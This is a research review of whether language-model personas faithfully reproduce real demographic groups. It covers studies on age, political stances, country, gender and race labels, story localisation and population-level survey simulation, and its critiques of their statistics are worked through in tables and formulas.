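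They object that the elderly residents rarely mentioned poor health, unfamiliar technology or traditional views. Sojib and colleagues treat some of the same themes as signs of stereotyping. Without data from real older people, neither study can establish how often such themes should appear. The difference in tasks may also explain the contrast. A story needs a problem, and failing eyesight or a confusing app provides one, whereas a person choosing between a diner and a fried chicken shop has little reason to discuss their health.

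The request for coffee is a memorable example but weak evidence. Chu and colleagues give no figures for how often their child persona behaved like an adult, and the eleven residents in their main experiment were all between 22 and 35. The setting may also have encouraged the request, since residents had to eat to restore the energy they lost during the day, and one of the three places to buy a meal was a coffee shop.

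Other work suggests that models can adjust at least the form of their language to a child's age. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which models played children of different ages. The models' sentences became longer and more complex as the simulated age increased, with a marked jump between the ages of one and two, when real children's language also develops quickly. A model that adjusts its sentences in this way could still give a simulated seven-year-old an adult's tastes.

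Nobody has shown that simulated children match real ones. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025), experts could reliably tell simulated children of different age groups apart. But the paper claims only that they are plausible, because there is no large collection of real conversations between children and AI systems for comparison. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) notes that earlier work also lacks a psychological benchmark for whether an AI agent reasons like a particular age group.

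### Varying one attribute at a time

Most of these studies test either class or age, and they use different models and tasks, so they cannot show whether one attribute affects writing more than another. *PersonaFactory* compares attributes directly in an experiment where models rewrote up to 194 real messages as if a particular kind of user had sent them. The sixteen personas each had just one attribute, and together they covered age, gender, education, occupation, hobbies, digital skills, attitude to AI and typical sentence length.

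Gemma 4 31B, Ministral 3 14B, GLM-4.7-Flash and MiniMax-M2.5 produced 12,845 usable rewrites. A language model judged whether each rewrite used the style associated with its attribute and whether it still made the same request. The table shows the results for age, gender and the two attributes closest to class, averaged over the four models.

| Attribute | Rewrites that took on its style | Rewrites that kept the request |
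|---|---|---|
| Age | 81.0% | 62.7% |
| Gender | 82.1% | 63.1% |
| Education | 80.8% | 62.0% |
| Occupation | 80.1% | 62.2% |

All eight attributes scored between 80.0% and 82.2% for style, and the researchers conclude that none had a distinguishably greater influence than any other. Scores varied far more between models, from about 61% for GLM to 96% for Ministral. Ministral scored high partly because it changed what the user was asking for. It kept the original request in only about 38% of its rewrites, compared with 77% for Gemma.

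At face value, this means age and education affect a model's style as much as gender does, even though personas include them less often.

But the scores could be similar because the judge's standard was lenient. A persona's gender should hardly show in a request for a Python program, yet gender had one of the highest scores. The researchers did not report how often the judge would have accepted a message rewritten without a persona. A plain, polite request could pass as the work of a woman, a 70-year-old or a graduate, depending on which label the judge was given. The researchers say their result does not show that each attribute is effective on its own.

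The original messages may also have affected the results. A message that a 25-year-old wrote and a model rewrote in the persona of a 70-year-old may still contain clues to the real author's age. Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Keepers*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and Gemini Pro rephrase or correct texts whose authors' traits they knew, including speeches by 710 members of the US Congress. They trained classifiers on the original texts to predict traits such as age group, gender and party. The classifiers were usually about as accurate on the rewritten texts, with only occasional significant declines. This could be because the rewrites kept the authors' subjects and opinions as well as parts of their style.

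## Whether political personas hold

Political identity is easier to check than age or class because it consists largely of opinions. A conservative persona should take conservative positions more often than a liberal one, and if it is described as supporting same-sex marriage, it should keep that view. Models are fairly good at following a persona's general political leaning, but less reliable when a stated view conflicts with the persona's political label.

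### Personas who disagree with their own side

In a Pew Research Center survey, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tests whether models can play such people. It calls a persona incongruous if its stated view is less common among people with its demographic attribute, and congruous if the view is more common. For example, a liberal who wants higher military spending is incongruous.

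They built their personas from Pew's survey data. For each question, they turned the two most extreme answers into opposing stances, such as that same-sex marriage is very good or very bad for society. They then kept the stances that divided the groups most, dropping any that fewer than 25% or more than 75% of respondents agreed with, because these were not controversial enough. They also dropped any with less than 5% support in one of the groups, so that the incongruous personas would be unusual but not bizarre. This left 60 stances: 20 on politics for liberal and conservative personas, 20 on race for Black and white personas, and 20 on gender for women and men.

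Seven models wrote statements that each persona would agree with but other people would not. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, two sizes of Llama 2 Chat and four versions of Tulu 2, which is also based on Llama 2. GPT-4 then judged which of the two opposing stances each statement supported. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that supported the assigned stance, so picking sides at random would score about 50. The table gives the averages for the seven models.

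| Subject | Stance with no demographic label | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

On average, models were 9.7 percentage points less steerable towards incongruous personas than congruous ones. The gap was widest for politics, at 16.6 points, and tended to be larger for stances that divided the groups more. Nearly all of the political gap came from conflicting labels. Adding one to a stance lowered the score by 15.7 points, while adding a matching label raised it by only 0.9.

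When the models failed to express an incongruous stance, they often argued for the view typical of the group. Liu, Diab and Fried suggest that the models overgeneralise from the label. But some of the failures may have been muddled statements rather than stereotyped ones, since the score depends on a choice between two sides. One statement supported citizenship for undocumented immigrants, but only after a rigorous background check and a large fine. GPT-4 counted it as support for a path to citizenship, while human raters thought it more likely to come from someone who wanted stricter enforcement.

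Some models also infer political views from persona labels that don't mention politics. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to a political test moved left when the prompt gave it only a gender, most of all for a non-binary persona. Llama 3.3's answers did not move for a man and moved only slightly for a woman or a non-binary person. A model that infers more politics from a label may be worse at playing personas whose stated politics are unusual for their group, but the study did not test this.

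All seven models in the 2024 study are now obsolete, and its results do not clearly show what to expect from newer ones. The political gap was 24 to 26 points in the 7B versions of Tulu 2 and 9 to 11 in the 70B versions, but about 15 points in Llama 2 Chat at both sizes. GPT-3.5 had a gap of 16.5 points on politics but almost none on race or gender.

The closest thing to a follow-up is *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and an 8B Mistral model to predict real Americans' survey answers from their backstories. On political questions, plain prompting gave the right answer only 13.8% of the time, while the researchers' own training method raised this to 48.4% for Llama.

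The figures suggest that the models may have given every respondent the same answers and that training merely changed which answers those were, rather than partly fixing a failure of political personas. All three models scored exactly 13.8% with plain prompting, with no variation between runs. In another condition, Llama and Qwen both averaged 30.5% with a standard deviation of 23.6, exactly what two runs scoring 13.8% and 47.2% would produce. Mistral also scored 47.2% with the full training method. Giving every respondent the same answers would explain why scores jumped between two fixed values. The main results also combine congruous and incongruous answers, so they do not show whether the 2024 gap persists.

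The 2024 study also compared multiple-choice answers with open-ended text. Liu, Diab and Fried gave each model the original Pew questions without a persona and noted which stance it favoured. The model was easier to steer towards that stance in 51.5% of cases, which is close to chance. How strongly it favoured a stance explained 1.8% of the variance in steerability. A model's default answers to a political survey are therefore a poor guide to which positions it can argue. Because the multiple-choice answers came from models without a persona, the comparison does not show whether a model with a persona would choose one answer and write another.

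### Opinions that appear only on their own subject

A political persona might also fade when the subject is not political. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, measured this while checking a tool that describes how two models differ. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a copy of itself that had a persona prompt, such as an instruction to answer like someone who is against immigration. They did this for 36 personas, in four steps:

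1. Both copies respond to statements on 36 subjects, one for each persona, and explain whether they would say such a thing.
2. For each subject, GPT-5 reads a sample of the responses and describes how the two copies differ.
3. Another model checks whether this description helps it tell which copy wrote responses that GPT-5 has not seen.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro decides whether the description identifies the assigned persona.

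A persona's recoverability is the share of the 35 *other* subjects on which the description identifies it. The average was 0.65.

| Persona | Recoverability |
|---|---|
| Opposes LGBTQ rights | 0.10 |
| Opposes immigration | 0.38 |
| Thinks abortion should be illegal | 0.42 |
| Supports gun rights | 0.46 |
| Politically conservative | 0.61 |
| Politically liberal | 0.64 |
| Believes in Hinduism | 0.86 |

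Pope and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores. They think the model rarely expresses opposition to LGBTQ rights or immigration because it tends to avoid harmful or exclusionary views. They also suggest that views on guns and abortion appear only when the question is relevant to those topics.

The second explanation may account for all four. The recovery rate was above 99% when the statements were about the persona's own subject, even for opposition to LGBTQ rights. A reluctant model should have expressed the persona least on those statements. Opposition to LGBTQ rights is also a narrow opinion, and someone who holds it has little reason to mention it when asked about mathematics. A score of 0.10 might therefore be realistic, but the study has no human responses to compare it with.

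Some older evidence suggests that training can make such views harder to elicit. In the 2024 study, the versions of Tulu 2 trained only on example answers scored 71.6 for the stance that same-sex marriage is very good for society and 76.8 for the stance that it is very bad. Llama 2 Chat, which was also trained on human feedback, scored 87.0 and 76.8. Only the liberal stance was easier to elicit from Llama 2 Chat, although the two sets of models also differed in their training data.

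A persona can have an effect even when its recoverability is low. Across all the personas, the tool found a statistically reliable difference between the two copies on 98.8% of the other subjects. Descriptions that failed to identify the persona usually included related but less specific traits. For example, an opponent of LGBTQ rights might be described as generally traditional, which would not count as a match.

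### The four corners of the political compass

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can play people from different parts of the political spectrum. It used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Four sizes of Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) and four of Qwen3 (4B to 32B) took the test with no persona, as a centrist and as a persona from each of the four corners. The researchers varied the language, wording and answer format 300 times for each persona, because each can change the result.

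A persona's score on each scale is the share of answers that fell on its side. Random answers would score 50%, and Gemma 3 1B scored this for every persona. The table gives the average of the other seven models and the results for Gemma 3 27B, which followed the personas most closely.

| Persona | Economic, seven models | Social, seven models | Economic, Gemma 3 27B | Social, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
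| Libertarian left | 70% | 79% | 84% | 94% |
| Libertarian right | 68% | 63% | 85% | 70% |
| Authoritarian left | 74% | 48% | 89% | 53% |
| Authoritarian right | 62% | 67% | 77% | 81% |

The authoritarian-left persona stands out because models assigned it gave left-wing answers to most of the economic questions but authoritarian answers to only about half of the social ones. Debevc and colleagues say the persona failed to move most of the models in the authoritarian direction.

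However, these percentages don't show how far each persona moved the answers. With no persona, the seven models gave authoritarian answers to about 37% of the social questions. The authoritarian-left persona raised this to 48%, and the authoritarian-right persona to 67%. The authoritarian-left persona therefore moved the answers in the right direction, but only about a third as far as the authoritarian-right persona did. Similarly, the libertarian-left persona's 79% is an increase of only about 16 points, because the models already gave libertarian answers to about 63% of the questions without a persona.

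Refusals do not explain the weak result for the authoritarian left. In a separate test where the models explained their answers, a search found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of this persona's explanations on social questions. Some answers seem in character. Gemma 3 27B rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. It also rejected "an eye for an eye", citing the social causes of crime.

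The test counts both answers as libertarian, but a real supporter of an authoritarian left-wing government might well reject racial superiority too. The questionnaire may therefore be partly at fault. Debevc and colleagues raise this possibility, along with gaps in the training data and the effects of safety training, but their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Comparing the personas with real people who hold these politics would help to do so.

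The centrist persona mainly made Gemma 3 27B express its views less strongly. The model chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" about 60% of the time with no persona and about 25% of the time as a centrist. But about two thirds of its answers as a centrist were still on the left or libertarian side, only slightly fewer than with no persona.

The explanations also allow a limited check on whether a persona's text agrees with its multiple-choice answers. The models wrote a response to each proposition and then chose the option that best matched it. When both the response and the choice were clear, they agreed 95% of the time. This is reassuring about the method, but the models could see their text when they chose, so a persona that answered a survey and wrote an essay on separate occasions might be less consistent.

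### Politics in introductions and in moral judgments

A persona can state its politics without acting on them. Xiao and colleagues tested eight models, and the personas stated their politics in 57% of introductions, according to an imperfect keyword count. The same personas judged 131 disputes, rating on a five-point scale whether the narrator or the other people were in the wrong. The personas' ideology explained 0.2% to 0.5% of the variance in these ratings, depending on the model.

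Even these tiny figures may overstate the effect. If personas were given political labels at random, the labels would still explain a little of the variance by chance. For *g* groups and *N* personas, the expected share is

$$\frac{g-1}{N-1}$$

With four ideologies and 1,144 personas, the expected share if ideology had no effect is 3/1,143, or 0.26%. Six of the eight models had a share of 0.2% or 0.3%, which is about that level, unless the researchers had already corrected for chance. Only Llama 3.1 8B (0.4%) and Qwen3 4B (0.5%) were clearly above it.

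An earlier study of the same disputes seems to contradict this. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, gave 500 personas to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, and found that ideology and personality affected the judgments more than any other attribute. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas most.

Both results could be right. Liu, Song and colleagues tested whether the groups' average ratings differed, not how much of the variance ideology explained. With 500 personas and 131 disputes, each model could produce 65,500 ratings, enough to make a difference statistically significant even if it explained only 0.1% of the variance. An attribute's effect can also be the strongest of the six they tested and still be weak.

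The earlier study also used mostly much larger models, and its personas had six kinds of attribute instead of 26. Xiao and colleagues gave their models conflicting instructions. In the persona prompt, they told the model that its judgments should reflect its assigned identity, but in the task prompt they told it to be an "impartial, third-person observer". A model following the second instruction might therefore set aside its persona's politics.

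A small share may not be a mistake. The disputes are about everyday relationships and come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Most such quarrels have no obvious left-wing or right-wing side. Hu and Collier found that even several facts about a rater together explain little of the variance in subjective ratings, so the true figure for ideology alone could easily be below 1% here.

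Neither study compares its personas with people of known politics who judged the same disputes. Liu, Song and colleagues selected disputes on which human raters disagreed, but politics may explain little of that disagreement. They cite research in which liberals put more weight on care and fairness, and conservatives on authority and loyalty. That research supports the direction of the differences they found but does not show how large they should be for these disputes.

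The stronger evidence of a fault is that some models' personas hardly disagreed with one another. In Qwen3 4B, all 1,144 personas gave the same rating in 17 of the 131 disputes, even though people had disagreed about every one of them. CoSER-Llama-8B's ratings, by contrast, were spread across most of the scale but were almost unrelated to ideology. Its personas may have disagreed because of their other attributes, or the ratings may have been largely random. Asking each persona to judge the same dispute several times would help distinguish these explanations.

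As with the self-introductions, only a comparison with people doing the same task could show whether the models underuse ideology. The test should also include disputes known to divide people along political lines, such as a family argument about a child's gender transition. If a persona's ideology made no difference to the model's responses even there, the model would be failing to express the persona.

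## Whether naming a country, gender or race brings a model closer to that group

Of the five attributes Xiao and colleagues counted, personas stated gender and country most often. Models also tend to surround racial labels with stereotyped words. But a persona can say she is a woman from Ghana and still answer every question as the model would have without those labels. Researchers test for this by comparing the model's answers, with and without the labels, to those of real group members. Country labels usually bring survey answers slightly closer to those of people in that country. When models rate texts, the labels "Black" and "woman" often move their ratings further from those of Black people and women.

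### Whose ratings models match without a profile

Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 open-weight models rate how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were. The models were versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. About six people had rated each text. The researchers ran each model first without a profile, then with a profile giving one or two facts about the rater's gender, age, race or education. They compared both sets of model ratings with those of the matching group, using the similarity score based on the earth mover's distance, where 1 is a perfect match.

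Without a profile, the models matched White people's ratings better than Black people's, by an average of 0.047 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.089 for the base models. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.047 is like having another 19% of the probability one point away from where it should be. The models also matched people with a college degree better than those with more or less education. Their scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01.

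Part of the racial gap arises because many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, and a single rating is harder to match than a range of several. When the researchers kept one random rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank, but every instruction-tuned model was still closer to White raters.

The group a model matches by default also depends on the task. On politeness, half of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to Asian raters. On offensiveness, nine of them were closest to people with no more than a high-school education. "White and college-educated" therefore describes an average over three tasks, and other tasks might give a different default.

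### Profiles that make the match worse

Adding a profile had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned models on average, but the effect varied by group. Profiles of White people and men slightly improved the match with those groups, while profiles of Black people, women and Asian people lowered the match with their own groups, by 0.033 for Black people. The losses were largest on offensiveness, at 0.074 for Black people, 0.035 for both women and Asian people, and 0.087 for Black women. On politeness, no minority profile lowered the match. In base models, every group's profile improved the match.

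Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles bring instruction-tuned models closer to majority groups and move them further from minority groups, by which they mean any group disadvantaged by known biases, including women. Education is an exception, since the match improved for people with a high-school education and worsened for people with graduate degrees. The gains also disappeared when the profile was written as an interview in which the rater states their own race or gender. In that format, the match worsened on average for all 16 groups, including White people and men. The evidence that profiles worsen the match for Black people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve it for White people.

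The Reddit comment on which four men nearly agreed (2, 2, 3 and 3) and four women were split (1, 1, 3 and 5) shows how hard these scores are to interpret. The comment attacks men who try to tell women what to do with their bodies. With no profile, Llama 3.1 70B gave the five points on the scale probabilities of 0, 0.07, 0.40, 0.52 and 0.01. This distribution is 0.97 from the men's ratings, for a score of 0.76, and 1.45 from the women's, for a score of 0.64.

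| Profile given to Llama 3.1 70B | Average rating | Match with men | Match with women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.47 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Man | 2.45 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Woman | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The man and woman profiles each improve the match with their own group. But the answers Llama gave as a man match the women's ratings better than the answers it gave as a woman. Without a profile, the model rated the comment as far more offensive than men or women did (their average was 2.5), so almost any reduction would have improved the match. The woman profile lowered the rating much too far. A better match with a label therefore does not prove that the label gave the model any information about the group.

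This comment is also untypical, since the woman profile usually made instruction-tuned models rate comments as more offensive and match women less well.

### Getting the difference right and the answer wrong

Across all the comments, the more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the worse the match became (correlation −0.93). On politeness, higher ratings tended to improve the match (0.75), because the models' ratings of the emails had started out far too low, averaging 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for people. The score therefore depends both on whether the model captures how a group differs from other people and on whether the profile happens to correct an error the model makes for everyone.

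Comparing the profiles with one another removes most of the error they share. The table shows the differences between groups, calculated from the averages that Occhipinti and colleagues report on the same scale from 0 to 1. These differences are approximate because not every group rated every text.

| Difference in average rating | Offensiveness: people | Offensiveness: models | Politeness: people | Politeness: models | Intimacy: people | Intimacy: models |
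|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 | +0.029 | −0.048 | +0.043 | +0.047 |
| Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.036 | −0.026 | −0.022 | −0.030 | +0.018 |
| Women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 | −0.004 | −0.011 | +0.029 | +0.014 |

The instruction-tuned models nearly matched the difference between Black and White people's judgments of intimacy, but they exaggerated the difference for offensiveness by half and reversed it for politeness. Men and women found the comments equally offensive, but the models' answers portrayed women as more easily offended.

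The result for Black raters on offensiveness looks better in this table than in the scores. Black people rated the comments as more offensive than White people did, and the models' ratings shifted in that direction. The match got worse because the instruction-tuned models' ratings were generally too high already. A researcher could learn something from these models about whether the two groups differ, but would get a better estimate of how offensive Black readers find a particular comment by leaving the label out.

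### How much a label could add

Hu and Collier found that facts about the raters explain little of the variance in the offensiveness and politeness ratings, among others. Their regression separates the effect of the text from the effect of who is rating it. Facts about the raters explained 2.9% of the variance for offensiveness and 1.4% for politeness, while the texts explained about 29% and 44%.

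This leaves very little for a label to do. Once the text is known, the 2.9% amounts to about 4% of the variance that remains. Removing it would shrink the typical error in predicting one person's rating by

$$1-\sqrt{1-0.04}\approx 2\%$$

The figure is not a strict ceiling. The regression assumes that an attribute has the same effect on every text, so it would miss women being more offended than men by one comment and less offended by another. The figure also describes individual ratings, not group averages. Large improvements are still suspicious, however. When Hu and Collier gave Llama 2 70B facts about the people who had rated some tweets for toxicity, the share of variance its answers explained rose from 17% to 40%, even though those facts explained only about 3%. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as a change in how the model used the rating scale.

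Personas worked better when people's answers depended more on facts about them. Hu and Collier also had models predict the answers of 600 Americans to 21 questions from an election survey. Their best 70-billion-parameter model captured about 81% of the variance that the regression could explain. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models captured almost nothing. These models are now obsolete, but even newer models can't use demographics to predict answers that don't depend on them.

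### Country personas and national surveys

Naming a country could tell a model more than naming a gender, because countries can differ a great deal. People in Jordan, for example, are far more religious than people in Britain. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* with 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, work and family life in many countries. They asked four models to answer "as if you are from" one of 13 countries, in a language spoken there.

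The table shows the average distance between a model's answers and those of the country's people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how far the persona moved the answers from those the model gave in English when no country was named.

| Model | Distance with no country | Distance with country persona | How far the answers moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.344 | 0.313 | 0.193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.311 | 0.291 | 0.192 |
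| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.368 | 0.309 | 0.216 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | 0.297 | 0.216 |

Naming a country brought all four models closer to that country's people, but only by 6% to 16% of the original distance. Their answers moved by about 0.2, while the distance shrank by 0.02 to 0.06, so most of the movement brought them no closer. Translating the question without naming a country helped even less, and left three of the four models slightly further away.

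Some of the remaining distance of about 0.3 comes from disagreement within each country rather than from model error. Each model gave one answer per question and country, and a single answer cannot match a population that disagrees. If half of a country's respondents chose one end of a scale and half chose the other, every possible answer would be 0.5 away from them on average.

The label helped most with questions about religion, such as how important God is in a person's life, and least with trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much people in India trust institutions and underestimated the high trust in China. The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States, whose people the models already resembled. Wedgwood and colleagues base these comparisons mainly on prompts that asked how someone from the country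 would answer, which worked better than personas in three of the four models.

Naming a country also tends to move a model's answers only part of the way towards that country's. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) placed answers on a map with two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. When asked to answer as a typical human, Gemma 4 31B landed among the Catholic countries of Europe. Naming a country moved it towards that country's real position, but not all the way. Across the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models tested, errors were fairly small for the United Kingdom and much larger for countries such as Ghana, and bigger models were not clearly better. Nine of the ten countries lie at the edges of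 the map, so the errors may be smaller for less unusual countries.

The answers for each country also varied too little. Abels and colleagues sampled 2,000 simulated respondents for each kind of prompt, and many of them had exactly the same position. Even so, nationality was one of the more useful facts to include. Adding it to a persona that already had other demographic attributes improved accuracy substantially.

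A persona could get each answer roughly right and still combine the answers in ways that real people do not. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), Williams, Weeber and colleagues checked whether simulated groups that score high on one question also score high on the questions correlated with it among real people. They gave Phi-3, a small, older model, ten personas, including a German, a Latin American and a conservative, and asked each 193 questions from the World Values Survey. The personas did not reproduce the human pattern of correlations. Fine-tuning the model on text by members of each group brought individual answers closer to those of real people but matched the correlations slightly less well.

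### Estimates of everyday norms

The broadest comparison between countries used models' estimates of survey ratings and did not assign personas. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as kissing, laughing or reading a newspaper, were in ten situations. Four models estimated each society's average rating for all 150 combinations. Their estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real averages did, and correlated only weakly with them.

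These two faults interact. Let *k* be the spread of a model's estimates across societies divided by the real spread, and *r* the correlation between the estimates and the real averages. Suppose also that the model is right about the average for the whole world. Its squared error, relative to giving every society that same average, is then

$$1+k^2-2kr$$

This is below 1 only if *r* is more than half of *k*. The table applies the formula to each model's average *k* and *r*, so the results are rough.

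| Model | Spread (*k*) | Correlation (*r*) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

For three of the four models, naming the society made the estimates almost no more accurate. Stretching the estimates to the full size of the real differences would make them less accurate. With *k* at 1, GPT-5's relative error would rise to 1.46, because stretching would exaggerate differences that the model often gets wrong. Survey noise accounts for a little of the mismatch, and correcting for it raises the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

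The models were fairly good at identifying which societies disapprove of kissing and flirting, but poor at identifying where people mind talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences when they find a behaviour vulgar. Similarly, in the World Values Survey, the models did best on differences in religion, which people often discuss.

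When the prompt named no society, three models gave ratings closest to the ones they had given for the United States. But the real ratings from 3 to 23 other societies, depending on the model, matched these ratings better than the real American ratings did.

Chae and colleagues reported the opposite error: their models exaggerated national differences when the prompt gave only a country. These models were smaller and played individual people answering questions about values and personality, so both results could be right. Naming a country evidently has no typical effect on the size of national differences.

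### Stories that change their names and keep their plots

Naming a country changes some of the substance of a model's survey answers, mainly on religion and other topics where countries are well known to differ. When the model writes stories, the label seems to change mostly names, food, places and sports.

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, using prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". The Norwegian stories had fjords and forest spirits, and the Israeli and Palestinian ones had olive trees. But most of the stories had the same plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a declining small town and revives it by organising a festival or other community event. In a story for Ghana, the young people have forgotten the village's traditions because of their smartphones,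 and the protagonist teaches them the old dances. A few Indian protagonists wanted to leave their village for an education, although many later came back.

In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this by having five models write children's stories on 125 topics for readers of 193 nationalities. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, all well behind current ones. They trained a classifier to identify the reader's nationality, which it did almost perfectly for GPT-4o mini. When they removed the words most strongly associated with each nationality, 9% to 17% of the vocabulary depending on the model, the classifier did no better than chance.

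They conclude that these words were the only thing distinguishing the stories. The test does not show this, because the classifier was trained on complete stories. If it relied on names such as Arjun and Haruto, it would fail without them even if the plots differed. A classifier trained on stories with these words removed would be a better test.

Their other measure is more convincing. With the national words removed, two GPT-4o mini stories on the same topic shared 2.5% of their four-word sequences if they were for the same nationality and 2.1% if they were for different ones. Both percentages are low, so the model was not filling in the blanks of a fixed text, but the small gap between them means that nationality made little difference to how much wording the stories shared. Some phrases, such as "there lived a young boy named" followed by a suitable name, appeared in stories for all 193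 nationalities.

Neither study included stories by people from these countries. Human-written children's stories may also share many phrases across countries, though most of the world's short fiction is probably not about reviving a small town. The prompts named the reader's or the story's nationality but did not ask the model to write as a person from that country, so assigning a persona might produce more varied plots.

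### Regions within a country

A national label also ignores differences within the country. For *TALES* (2025), Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues used six models to generate 540 stories about people from particular parts of India, such as the childhood of someone brought up in Chennai. They asked 108 readers from 71 places to look for mistakes in how the stories portrayed the readers' own cultures. The readers found at least one mistake in 88% of the stories, and an average of more than five per story. Mistakes were more common in stories set on the edges of cities and in stories written in languages with less training text.

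Only a local would notice some of the mistakes. One reader in a preliminary study pointed out that a story described khakhra, a Gujarati snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast, when people normally buy or store it ready to eat. The model chose a food from the right region but got its everyday use wrong, much as the stories for other countries combined the right symbols with a generic plot.

The 88% figure overstates the cultural errors, because the readers also marked errors in grammar, fact and logic. Bhagat and colleagues did not ask the readers to check stories by local writers, where they might also have found mistakes.

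Data on how people in each region would answer are also scarce. *Common to Whom?* (2026) collected answers to 611 questions about everyday customs, such as the usual gift for new parents, from five participants in each of five regions of India. Five people may be enough to identify a custom that nearly everyone shares, but one unusual answer changes a region's result by 20 percentage points.

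## What simulated populations get right and wrong

Companies and pollsters that simulate surveys usually want to know about a population rather than any one persona. Errors in individual personas can cancel out in the total, so a simulated population may be more accurate than its members. But the total can also be right when the answers of most groups are wrong, and then comparisons between groups will be misleading.

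### Scoring a whole population

The Population Fidelity framework, which da Silva and colleagues published in September 2026, separates these cases. It divides a population into groups and compares a model's answers with real survey answers on three measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Accuracy is one minus the average earth mover's distance between each group's real answers and the model's.
- Adaptability shows whether the groups differ from one another by the right amount. The researchers measure the distance between the answers of every pair of groups, then divide the model's median distance by the survey's. If the ratio is above 1, they invert it, so that doubling the real differences costs as much as halving them.
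- Structure shows whether the same pairs of groups are close together or far apart. It is the rank correlation between the model's list of distances and the survey's, with negative values counted as 0.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

$$\text{score}=(\text{accuracy}\times\text{adaptability}\times\text{structure})^{1/3}$$

A zero on any measure makes the whole score zero, however good the other two are.

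Suppose a real population has three groups of equal size, and 20% of group A, 50% of group B and 80% of group C answer yes to a question. The table shows scores for three hypothetical models, all of which get the overall figure of 50% right.

| Model's answers for A, B and C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0%, 50%, 100% | 0.87 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
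| 80%, 20%, 50% | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With only two possible answers, the distance between two groups is the difference in their shares answering yes. The model in the middle row is wrong by 20, 0 and 20 percentage points, an average of 13.3, so its accuracy is 0.87. The real gaps between pairs of groups are 30, 30 and 60 points, and the model's are 50, 50 and 100. The ratio of the medians is 50/30, or 1.67, which inverts to 0.60. The widest gap is between A and C in both the real data and the model's, so the structure score is perfect. In the bottom row, the gaps are the right size overall, but the widest is between A and B.

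The overall score can be high even when a model reverses the order of the groups. A model that answered 80%, 50% and 20% would have the order backwards but the distances between the groups correct. Its adaptability and structure would both be 1, and only its accuracy would be lower, at 0.60. Its overall score would be 0.84, higher than that of the model that exaggerated the differences but had the order right. Anyone using the framework therefore also needs to check the direction of the differences.

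### Machine bias

The framework's first application uses data from Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues' *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025). They took World Values Survey answers about happiness, political position, religious attendance and trust in other people from respondents in Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States. They sorted respondents into 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Models including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, all now old, then answered as members of each group.

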